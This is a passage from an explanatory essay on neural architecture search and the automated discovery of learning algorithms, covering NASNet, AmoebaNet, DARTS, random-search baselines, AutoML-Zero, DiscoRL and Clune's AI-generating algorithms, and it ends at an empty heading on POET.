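Programs had evolved small network layouts for decades, but modern work on NAS began at Google. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. Its main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The networks the controller described consisted mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to detect patterns such as edges. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, and which earlier layers to connect to it.

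The search repeated four steps:

1. The controller samples a layout, one choice at a time.
2. The program trains a network with that layout on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 validation images and converts this into a reward.
4. It adjusts the controller's weights to make choices that led to above-average rewards more likely.

The last step uses a standard rule from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

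$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b),$$

where $m$ is the number of layouts in a batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices in a layout, $R_k$ is the reward for layout $k$, and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. Suppose the controller gives two filter sizes a probability of 50% each and picks the larger one. If the reward is 0.94 and the average is 0.90, a step of size 1 on its two preference scores raises the probability of the larger size to about 51%. The reward doesn't show which of the many choices in the layout deserved the credit, so the controller needs thousands of trials.

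After 12,800 trials, the best layout had an error of 4.47% on new images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which made the network five times as large and reduced the error to 3.65%. A similar hand-designed network had reached 3.74%, and a more refined one 3.46%. People had also decided where the network would shrink the image and grouped its 39 layers into 13 blocks.

Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeated unit of a network that processes text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against the previous best of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next word as hard to predict as it is for the model, so lower is better. The new cell had much in common with the LSTM, a popular hand-designed cell from 1997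 that had inspired the search space.

The image search used 800 GPUs at once. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that it took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days.

### NASNet: searching for a cell

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation to 2,000 GPU-days, on faster GPUs, by searching for small modules called cells instead of a whole network. The researchers chose the overall layout themselves, a stack of many copies of two cells. One cell keeps the image the same size and the other halves its height and width. All copies of a cell have the same structure but separate weights.

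The controller filled in five blocks in each cell. For each block, it picked two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers had chosen the 13 available operations because they were common in existing image networks.

Because the networks were built from cells, the researchers could search with small networks and then build large ones by stacking more copies of the cells. They found the cells on CIFAR-10 and then trained a larger stack on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. This network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network not yet published, reached the same accuracy but needed almost 80% more computation per image. A small NASNet for phones scored 74.0%, about three points more than hand-designed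 networks that used a similar amount of computation.

### AmoebaNet: evolution with a limited lifespan

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the NASNet search space, with a slightly different list of operations, but replaced the controller with evolution. The search started with 100 random designs. In each cycle it drew 25 designs from the population at random and copied the most accurate one with a small random change, such as a different connection or operation. It trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest design.

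Earlier methods usually removed the worst design from the population. Because training involves chance, a mediocre design that scored well once could stay and produce many copies. Real and colleagues instead gave every design a limited lifespan, so a layout could survive only if its descendants also trained well. They called this method regularised evolution.

"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times under identical conditions. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended with similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster at the start and found networks that needed less computation to run. The best-known network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at NASNet-A's size and 83.9% after people enlarged it about fivefold. It was the first evolved image classifier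 to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet.

Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. These GPUs could perform about 4 trillion operations a second, so a run used at most about $10^{21}$ FLOP. Cotra's estimate for biological evolution, $10^{41}$ FLOP, is about $10^{20}$ times larger. However, the program evolved only the wiring inside two cells, while people supplied the operations and gradient descent trained the weights.

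### ENAS: sharing weights

These searches trained thousands of networks, recorded their accuracy and threw away their weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses weights across candidates. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections and operations, so two candidates with the same convolution in the same place use the same weights for it.

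The program alternates between training the shared weights on candidates that the controller samples and training the controller on the validation scores that candidates get with those weights. It then takes the best of several sampled designs and trains it from scratch. The search for image cells took 11.5 hours on a single GPU. The resulting network's error on CIFAR-10 was 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. But the shared weights are a compromise among many candidates, so a design that does well with them may not be the best when trained with its own weights.

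### DARTS: a search by gradient descent

Both evolution and reinforcement learning treat a design as a list of separate choices that the program can only try and score. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, turned these choices into continuous quantities, so that gradient descent could adjust them. During the search, each connection applies all the candidate operations at once and mixes their results. Every operation $o$ in the set $\mathcal{O}$ has an adjustable score $\alpha_o$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

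$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\,o(x)$$

If three operations all have a score of 0, each gets a share of one third. If training moves the scores to 1, 0 and −1, the shares become about 67%, 24% and 9%. At the end of the search, the program keeps only the strongest operations.

The program has to find good scores $\alpha$ and good weights $w$ together. Liu and colleagues wrote this as a problem on two levels:

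$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(\alpha),\alpha\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^{*}(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The right-hand part is again the inner loop and the left-hand part the outer loop, which here uses the validation data. Solving this exactly would require full training after every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS instead estimates the trained weights by taking a single step of gradient descent from the current ones:

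$$w^{*}(\alpha)\approx w-\xi\,\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the step. The program adjusts the design to reduce the validation loss at that estimated point, then takes an ordinary training step with the weights, and repeats.

DARTS depends on using separate validation data to adjust the design. When Liu and colleagues adjusted design and weights together on all the data, the resulting networks had errors of 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure, which was worse than random search. Using separate data for each reduced the error to 2.76%. The search took four GPU-days and covered a space of about $10^{18}$ designs. The weakness of DARTS is that the final network differs from the mixture trained during the search, because the method removes the weaker operations and increases the number of cells from 8 to 20.

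### Random search catches up

Measuring how much a search strategy contributes requires a simple baseline. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two. Random sampling measures the average design in the search space. Random search uses the same budget as the method under test to try many random designs and keep the best. If random designs already do well, the good results come from the search space and the training procedure.

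Early papers often used weak baselines. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random design on each task. Liu and colleagues tried 24 random designs for images and 8 for text. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS and stopped training unpromising designs early. They trained each random design for one pass through the data, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and continued in this way up to 300 passes. This let them test more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

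On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS figure, and Liu and colleagues had got a worse 58.6 when they retrained its cell. On CIFAR-10, the design from random search had an average error of 3.03% over ten training runs, and 2.85% in the best run. Li and Talwalkar concluded that random search was at least as good as ENAS on both tasks. Their conclusion is fair for Penn Treebank but generous for CIFAR-10, where it depends on comparing the best of ten runs with the 2.89% that Pham and colleagues reported for ENAS.

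Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with shared weights, which removed the need for a controller or a softmax mixture. On CIFAR-10, this came close to DARTS:

| Method | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, as published | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
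| Random search, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

All of these networks have between 2 and 5 million weights and were trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. The budget for ENAS covers one search, while those for DARTS and random search with shared weights cover running several searches and selecting the best result. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached 55.5, slightly better than DARTS at 55.7, but a second attempt with different random numbers reached only 56.5.

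Chance affected the other methods too. When Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times, the design that looked best after 100 passes through the data was the worst of the four after 600. They also checked 12 NAS papers from leading conferences, and none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

### Why the search space does most of the work

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination, they trained eight designs found by the method and eight random designs from the same search space, using the same training procedure. The random designs were better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only PDARTS beat the random designs on all five datasets. Random sampling is also easier to beat than random search, which picks the best of the random designs it tries.

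Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Liu and colleagues' published result for DARTS, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that average. Chance in training also affects how such similar designs rank. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 of them twice, about a quarter of all pairs changed order between the two runs.

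This narrow range explains why random search does so well. The rules of the search space had already excluded most bad networks. Every design stacked cells with shortcuts between them and used operations that had worked in earlier networks. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with deliberately clumsy ones, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure around the operations mattered more than the operations.

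Training mattered even more. Changes such as cutout, longer training and wider layers raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best training procedure, one of eight random designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

Search strategies can still help despite these results. Real and colleagues found that evolution beat random search under controlled conditions, and Zoph and colleagues found an advantage of over one point for reinforcement learning after brief training. A wider search space would leave more room for a good strategy to help, but it would also contain many more bad designs, so the search would need more trials to find the good ones. Researchers had reduced the computation NAS needed largely by removing bad designs in advance, which requires knowing roughly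 what a good design looks like.

### What search did for language models

A team mostly at Google designed the transformer by hand and published it in 2017, seven months after Zoph and Le's paper. Zoph and Le's search for text models could not have found it with any amount of compute, because the search covered only recurrent cells and the transformer processes text without recurrence.

Once the transformer existed, search could improve it. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search that started from the transformer and could add other components. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the resulting Evolved Transformer combined convolutions with attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate words to one another. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists its English-to-German translation score as 29.8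 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 29.2 for an ordinary transformer. The same paper reports 29.7 for a smaller transformer chosen by random search, though that model also went through a special three-stage training process.

*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000, using 200 of Google's TPU chips. It describes a DARTS-style search that cost about $1,250 and found a model that translated slightly better in three of four comparisons.

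In 2021, So and colleagues tried a more open search space. They let evolution rearrange the basic operations in a transformer's program, such as additions and multiplications, instead of choosing from a list of promising layers that people had drawn up. The search produced a model called Primer, and most of its improvement came from squaring the output of one simple function and adding a short convolution inside attention. With 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed about a third of the usual training computation to match a standard transformer's performance. However, the search had started with a working transformer, and Primer was still recognisably a transformer.

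### Making existing models cheaper to run

By 2025 and 2026, much of the work on NAS for language models aimed to make trained models faster. NVIDIA's Puzzle, from 2024, starts with a trained model and trains several replacements for each of its parts that need less computation. It measures how much each replacement harms the output and how much time it saves, then calculates the best combination for a particular chip. NVIDIA used it to reduce a Llama model from 70 billion weights to 51 billion, which more than doubled the text it could process per second and preserved about 98% of its benchmark accuracy.

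Other searches focus on attention. In full attention, the model compares each new word, or piece of a word, with everything before it, so long texts take a lot of computation. Linear attention replaces the earlier text with a summary of fixed size, which is faster but loses details. Many recent models mix the two, and a search can decide which layers need full attention. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron (2025) does this with a trained model and leaves many of its weights unchanged. *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a search in a 24-layer model that needed no further training. With full attention in four well-chosen layers, the model recalled information as well as a version with twelve.

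These searches now need very little compute. *DASH* (2026) presents a DARTS-style search that chooses a mix of attention types in minutes on a single GPU. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) works towards choosing the type separately for each piece of text. The searches need so little compute partly because the original model has already been trained, and its abilities came from that training.

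### From a better layout to a mind

Byrnes described architecture search as adjusting settings within a human design, and the results above mostly fit that description. Even the Primer search, which had the most freedom, changed details of a layout people invented. Picking one of the $10^{18}$ designs in the DARTS search space takes about 60 bits of information, less than Byrnes guessed for the connections between regions of the cortex. Nobody knows how to define a search space that contains a mind but leaves out nearly everything else.

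Estimating performance is a further obstacle. A few minutes or hours of training are enough to give an image classifier a useful score, but no comparably quick test shows whether a small network would become generally intelligent if enlarged and trained for months. Testing 20,000 candidates at the estimated scale of the largest training run of 2026 would take about $4\times10^{30}$ FLOP. Small trials would take much less compute, but their rankings may not hold at larger sizes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the number of cells moved some image classifiers up to 18 places in a ranking of 32.

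## Searching for the learning rule: AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL

Architecture search determines where a network's weights go, but gradient descent, which people invented, still trains them. A more ambitious approach is to search for the learning rule itself. A network with a mediocre layout usually still learns something if its learning rule works, but under most possible rules a network learns nothing. In the one-weight network, the first step of gradient descent reduced the loss from 16 to 0.64. A rule with one wrong sign would have raised it to about 52.

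A good learning rule is also more valuable than a good network layout, because it can train many networks on many tasks. Byrnes expects people to design an AGI's learning algorithm, partly because people had invented every successful learning algorithm that Byrnes knew of in 2021. Two Google projects, AutoML-Zero (2020) and DiscoRL (2025), test how well search can find learning algorithms.

### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from school mathematics

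Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for complete learning algorithms, including the model, its starting weights and the rule that trains it. Each candidate is a short program with three parts:

- **Setup** runs once and can fill the memory with starting values.
- **Predict** receives an example, such as the numbers that describe an image, and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory.
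- **Learn** receives the right answer and can change anything in memory.

The memory holds single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). The instructions come from a list of 65 operations at roughly high-school level, such as addition, sine, and multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, so a program can use gradients only if the search builds them from simpler operations.

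To score a program, the system runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new ones. The score is the program's median accuracy over several tasks.

AutoML-Zero searches with regularised evolution, the method that also produced AmoebaNet. Its population starts with empty programs, and each new program is usually a mutated copy of the best of ten drawn at random. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one part of the program with random ones, or change one detail of an instruction, such as the memory address it reads.

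Each test had to be tiny. A typical task was to tell two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs apart after a random projection reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The system also stopped weak programs early, and it compared each program's first 20 predictions with those of earlier programs to avoid testing duplicates. Each processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, the 10,000 processes in the main experiment could evaluate around $10^{13}$ programs in five days.

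### How rare working programs are

Real and colleagues used random search to measure how rare working programs are. In their simplest problem, the right answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers, and the program has to learn the weights. They made this easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the program's length to match. Even so, only about one random program in $10^7$ did better than a standard method trained by gradient descent. For similarly simple problems, solutions were as rare as about one in $10^{12}$. By contrast, Yang and colleagues trained random designs from the DARTS search space, and every one worked well.

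Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on the simplest problem, and its advantage grew as solutions became rarer. When a small neural network generated the answers, only evolution found a solution. Evolution can succeed because partly right programs score slightly better than useless ones, so improvements accumulate. Simple learning algorithms can therefore be reached through small improvements, though this does not show that a general mind can be.

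The search also needed a lot of computing power. In a simplified version of the experiment, 53% of runs with 1,000 processes produced an algorithm that beat a plain neural network, compared with 10% of runs with 100 processes and none with 10. The full system also exchanged programs between processes, skipped duplicates, added tasks with handwritten digits and stopped weak candidates early. Without these four improvements, none of 30 runs with 1,000 processes succeeded.

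### What evolution rediscovered

In one experiment, the right answers came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. When the search used a single teacher, evolution simply wrote that teacher's weights into the program. With 100 different teachers, no fixed set of weights would do, and evolution produced a program that learns them from examples. With clearer variable names and the instructions condensed, Real and colleagues' program is:

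```
Setup:
    W1   = matrix of tiny random numbers
    w2   = vector of small random numbers
    rate = 4.1

Predict(x):
    h      = W1 · x
    output = w2 · max(0, h)

Learn(x, answer):
    active = 1 where h is at least 0, otherwise 0
    step   = rate × (answer − output) × active
    W1     = W1 + outer_product(step × w2, x)
    w2     = w2 + step
```

Predict is a two-layer neural network. Learn is almost exactly backpropagation, the standard way to trace an error back through the layers and calculate each weight's gradient. Its last line differs from exact gradient descent, which would change each weight in `w2` in proportion to the strength of its neuron's signal. The evolved program uses only whether the neuron is active. If the rate times the error is 0.1 and the signal is 0.3, the exact change is 0.03 and the evolved one is 0.1. The direction is still right, so the program can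 learn.

People helped this search considerably by allowing only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent and by fixing the number of instructions in each part.

The main experiment gave the search more freedom. Program length could vary, and Predict and Learn could each use any of 58 operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tuned the best program's constants and tested it on full-size images. They tuned the hand-designed methods with as much computation as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

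| Source of the two-category task | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The program makes two noisy copies of the input and multiplies them together through a matrix of weights. It scales each gradient to the same length and predicts with the sum of its weights from throughout training instead of the latest weights. Researchers already knew versions of these techniques. Removing the summed weights reduced accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, while removing the noise reduced it by 0.16.

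Evolution also adapted algorithms to their training conditions in further runs that started from the rediscovered neural network. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which can prevent a model from memorising its data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did this. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

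AutoML-Zero's programs were still far behind the best image classifiers. Its best program reached 84% accuracy on two categories of CIFAR-10, whereas networks from architecture search exceeded 97% on all ten. AutoML-Zero's programming language also could not express convolution, and because it had no loops, evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

### Meta-gradients

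AutoML-Zero learns only a score from each trial. A meta-gradient also shows how the outcome of learning would change if the learning rule changed slightly. In the one-weight network, let the learning rate $\eta$ be the part of the rule to improve. One step of gradient descent takes the weight from 1 to $w_1=1+16\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ is 2.6 and the slope of the loss there is −3.2. The chain rule gives

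$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\eta}=\frac{dw_1}{d\eta}\times\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw_1}=16\times(-3.2)=-51.2.$$

The negative sign means that a higher learning rate would have given a lower loss. With a step size of 0.0005, the outer loop raises the learning rate to 0.1256. One step from the same starting weight of 1 now leaves a loss below 0.001 instead of 0.64. The same calculation works if the learning rule is a neural network with thousands of weights.

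Meta-gradients take a lot of compute because the calculation has to go back through every update the learner made. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reordered the calculation so that the computer stores fewer intermediate results, which cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%. Even so, most systems go back through only a short window of updates, which can favour rules whose benefits appear quickly.

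### Learned Policy Gradient, the forerunner of DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each action. Most methods also train a value function, which predicts future reward, and use its later predictions to help correct its earlier ones. This is called bootstrapping. For example, a driver who expected a 30-minute trip but, ten minutes in, expects another 35 minutes can correct the first estimate to 45 without waiting to arrive.

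*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a search could discover such ideas. The agent outputs a policy and 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), reads a short stretch of the agent's experience from end to beginning. It outputs how to adjust the probability of each action the agent took and what the 30 numbers should have been. LPG receives rewards and action probabilities but not the agent's observations, so the same rule can work in very different environments.

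The researchers trained LPG with meta-gradients on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect. The 30 numbers came to contain nearly all the information in a value function, and LPG used later predictions to correct earlier ones. The search had therefore rediscovered both ideas. A version given a ready-made value function did much worse on these environments.

LPG also worked on Atari games, which were not part of its training. Agents trained with it beat human scores on 14 games, but it still performed worse than standard hand-designed methods such as A2C. Its Atari results improved as the number of toy training environments grew, which was a reason to try the method on a larger and more varied set.

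### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*. They call the resulting rule DiscoRL and the network that contains it the meta-network. Discovery repeats four steps with many agents in parallel:

1. Each agent acts in its own environment. At every moment it outputs a policy $\pi$, predictions $y$ about its situation and predictions $z$ about each possible action. Nobody assigns a meaning to $y$ or $z$.
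2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of these outputs, together with the rewards and the ends of episodes. It produces targets $\hat{\pi}$, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{z}$, which are what the agent should have output.
3. Gradient descent changes the agent's weights $\theta$ to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the weights $\eta$ of the meta-network.

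In simplified form, each agent's loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{u\in\{\pi,y,z\}}D(\hat{u},u_\theta)\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}(\theta),$$

where the sum covers the policy and both kinds of prediction, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the agent's experience, and $D$ measures how far an output is from its target. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}$ trains some additional outputs, including an ordinary estimate of each action's value. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability and the target is 70% left. With a standard choice of $D$, the distance is 0.082. An update that raises the probability of going left to 60% reduces it to 0.022.

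The meta-gradient in step 4 has the same form as in the one-weight example:

$$\nabla_{\eta}J(\eta)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_{\eta}\theta)\,(\nabla_{\theta}J(\theta))\big]$$

Here $J$ is the total reward the agents collect. The first factor describes how the agents' weights would have differed under a slightly different rule, and the second describes how reward would change with those weights. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Once the rule has been discovered, researchers can keep the meta-network fixed and use it to train new agents from scratch.

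### What DiscoRL achieved

Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, using agents that played 57 Atari games. A summary of their paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, normally on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also took less time to run than MuZero, a leading hand-designed system that plans ahead. The agents that achieved the score started from scratch, but the rule itself came from training on the same games, so the score does not show that the rule works elsewhere.

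The learning rule Disco57 also performed well in new environments. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it beat the published methods it was compared with. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it would have ranked third in a 2021 competition, without extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

Oh and colleagues then discovered a second rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, to the training environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban. The greater variety of tasks probably helped, but the search also used nearly twice as much computation, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

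Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. Each core can perform about 60 trillion operations a second, so Disco57 used at most about $1.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP and Disco103 at most about $2.7\times10^{22}$. The maximum for Disco57 is about 15 times that for one AmoebaNet search, but less than a ten-thousandth of the extrapolated figure for the largest training run of 2026. The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to only three ordinary experiments on each. These figures leave out the failed attempts and earlier research that led to the method.

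The discovered predictions differ from a value function. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that they often spike before large rewards, carry information about how random the agent's later choices will be, and depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do. Changing later predictions also changes earlier targets, so DiscoRL, like LPG, discovered a form of bootstrapping. Nobody has fully explained what each prediction means.

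### What people still fixed

| Part of the system | AutoML-Zero | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Three-part programs built from 65 operations | A recurrent network that sets targets |
| The learner | Left to the search | A network with a fixed list of outputs |
| Tasks | Image categories and simple numerical problems | Games and three-dimensional tasks |
| Signal | Accuracy or error on new examples | Reward from the environment |
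| Outer optimiser | Regularised evolution | Gradient descent with meta-gradients |

AutoML-Zero left more to the search, but its results were modest. DiscoRL started much closer to existing methods. Its meta-network is an LSTM, a human-designed architecture, and its agents still learn by gradient descent. People also chose how to measure the distance between outputs and targets, and kept a conventional value estimate among the agent's outputs. The difference in results fits Hannun's trade-off, in which fewer assumptions leave a larger space to search.

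Using a human-designed method in the outer loop does not necessarily limit the learning rule that the search finds. Oh and colleagues trained LPG with a standard policy gradient, yet LPG outperformed A2C, a hand-designed method from the same family, on most of the training environments. But a search cannot correct a poorly chosen reward or set of tasks, because it has no other measure of success.

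### Learning rules from language models

Language models can propose learning rules as readable code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training a neural network as the rule, and with having a second network or a formula imitate the trained rule. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed only tens of full tests. The earlier evolutionary search that found the optimiser Lion evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run, even though it started from hand-designed methods.

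The language model worked best when a rule had few, familiar inputs and there was already a good algorithm to improve. In one comparison, its variations on the popular method PPO did worst in the environments used for the search but best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. When Goldie and colleagues asked the model for an optimiser with 20 inputs and no memory, many proposals produced errors and the best one performed very badly. They couldn't use the language model for LPG because they had no suitable algorithm to start from. They concluded that neural-network rules scale best to many inputs. However, they trained each rule only once, and newer language models might do better.

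A year later, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to evolve complete update rules. The researchers kept the policy network, its optimiser and the training loop fixed. In 65% of cases the language model rewrote one component of a rule, and in the rest it combined two rules. The researchers prohibited value bootstrapping and other standard mechanisms to encourage new ideas.

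Each candidate required 25 full training runs, five in each of five environments. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a search of ten generations used about 50 GPU-days. Only GPT-5.2 produced competitive rules. The two best rules learn a model of the environment and use short plans or simulations to improve the policy.

Sygkounas and colleagues compared these two rules with four standard methods in ten environments, including five that the search had not used. By average score, the better evolved rule beat every standard method in three environments, tied with the best one in two, and fell behind in five. In a simulated swimming task, the better evolved rule scored 248 and the best standard method 95. In a walking task, the scores were 1,604 and 4,595. These are the best scores at any point in training, and the evolved rules often performed worse later. The researchers acknowledge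 that the rules recombine existing mechanisms rather than introduce a fundamentally new kind of update.

### Can search find competitive learning algorithms?

DiscoRL shows that automated search can find a competitive learning algorithm, at least for agents that play games. Byrnes's observation that humans had invented every successful learning algorithm was a reasonable summary in 2021, when AutoML-Zero had mostly rediscovered known techniques and LPG still lagged behind A2C. It no longer supports a general rule that automated search never finds such algorithms. However, the best evidence for DiscoRL comes from environments with a fixed list of possible actions and does not yet extend to robots.

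Byrnes also argued that long trials would give an outer loop only dozens of bits of information, too few to invent a new way of learning. DiscoRL partly avoids this problem because it does not wait for each agent to finish learning, and every meta-gradient contains a number for each weight in the meta-network. But this works only if a rule's benefits show up within a fairly short series of updates. Success in games is little evidence that the same method would find a rule for building up knowledge over months, the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks an AGI will need.

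## AI-generating algorithms: evolving the environments as well

People chose the games DiscoRL used to learn its rule. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating the choice of training environments, the network layout and the learning rule. An AI-generating algorithm would start from simple conditions and produce general intelligence on its own, as evolution did. This proposal is the most direct case for using search in place of a known design.

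### The manual approach and the alternative

AI research usually follows what Clune calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. Clune lists dozens of candidates, from convolution to planning and theory of mind. Someone then has to combine them, a step researchers rarely discuss. A module may work well with some parts and badly with others, and each part may be hard to understand. Clune thinks this could take a very large team many years, like the Apollo programme, while science mostly rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

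An AI-GA has three "pillars": automated search for network architectures, automated search for learning algorithms, and automatic generation of the environments in which agents learn. Clune considered the third the least studied and probably the hardest.

Clune gives several reasons why AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) may be a faster path. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but networks that learned their own features replaced those detectors after 2012. Clune expects learning to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning in the same way. An AI-GA could also immediately use any increase in computing power, and a small team could start work on one now. Evolution produced general intelligence, which shows that the approach can work, although observation selection effects make it hard to say how much luck that took.

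Clune is far from certain that an AI-GA will produce general AI first. The manual approach needs less computation, so it could succeed before there is enough to run an AI-GA. An AI-GA also needs building blocks, such as artificial neurons and populations of agents, though Clune expects it to need fewer than the manual approach does.

### Why not select for intelligence directly?

Clune doubts that it would work to generate environments by rewarding those that make agents more intelligent, even if researchers agreed on a measure of intelligence. Someone who gave IQ tests to bacteria and bred the best performers would make no progress, because all of them would score zero. A measure can also steer the search in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for slightly faster ovens would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

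Another option is self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. This has produced superb Go players, but the game never changes, so an agent that only plays Go will not learn to write poetry, however long it trains.

Clune therefore prefers open-ended search, which, like nature, keeps generating new challenges and solving them without a final goal. Gazelles, for example, create an opportunity for cheetahs, which create one for the microbes that live inside them. Clune hopes general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to a challenge that such a search generates.

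### How POET works

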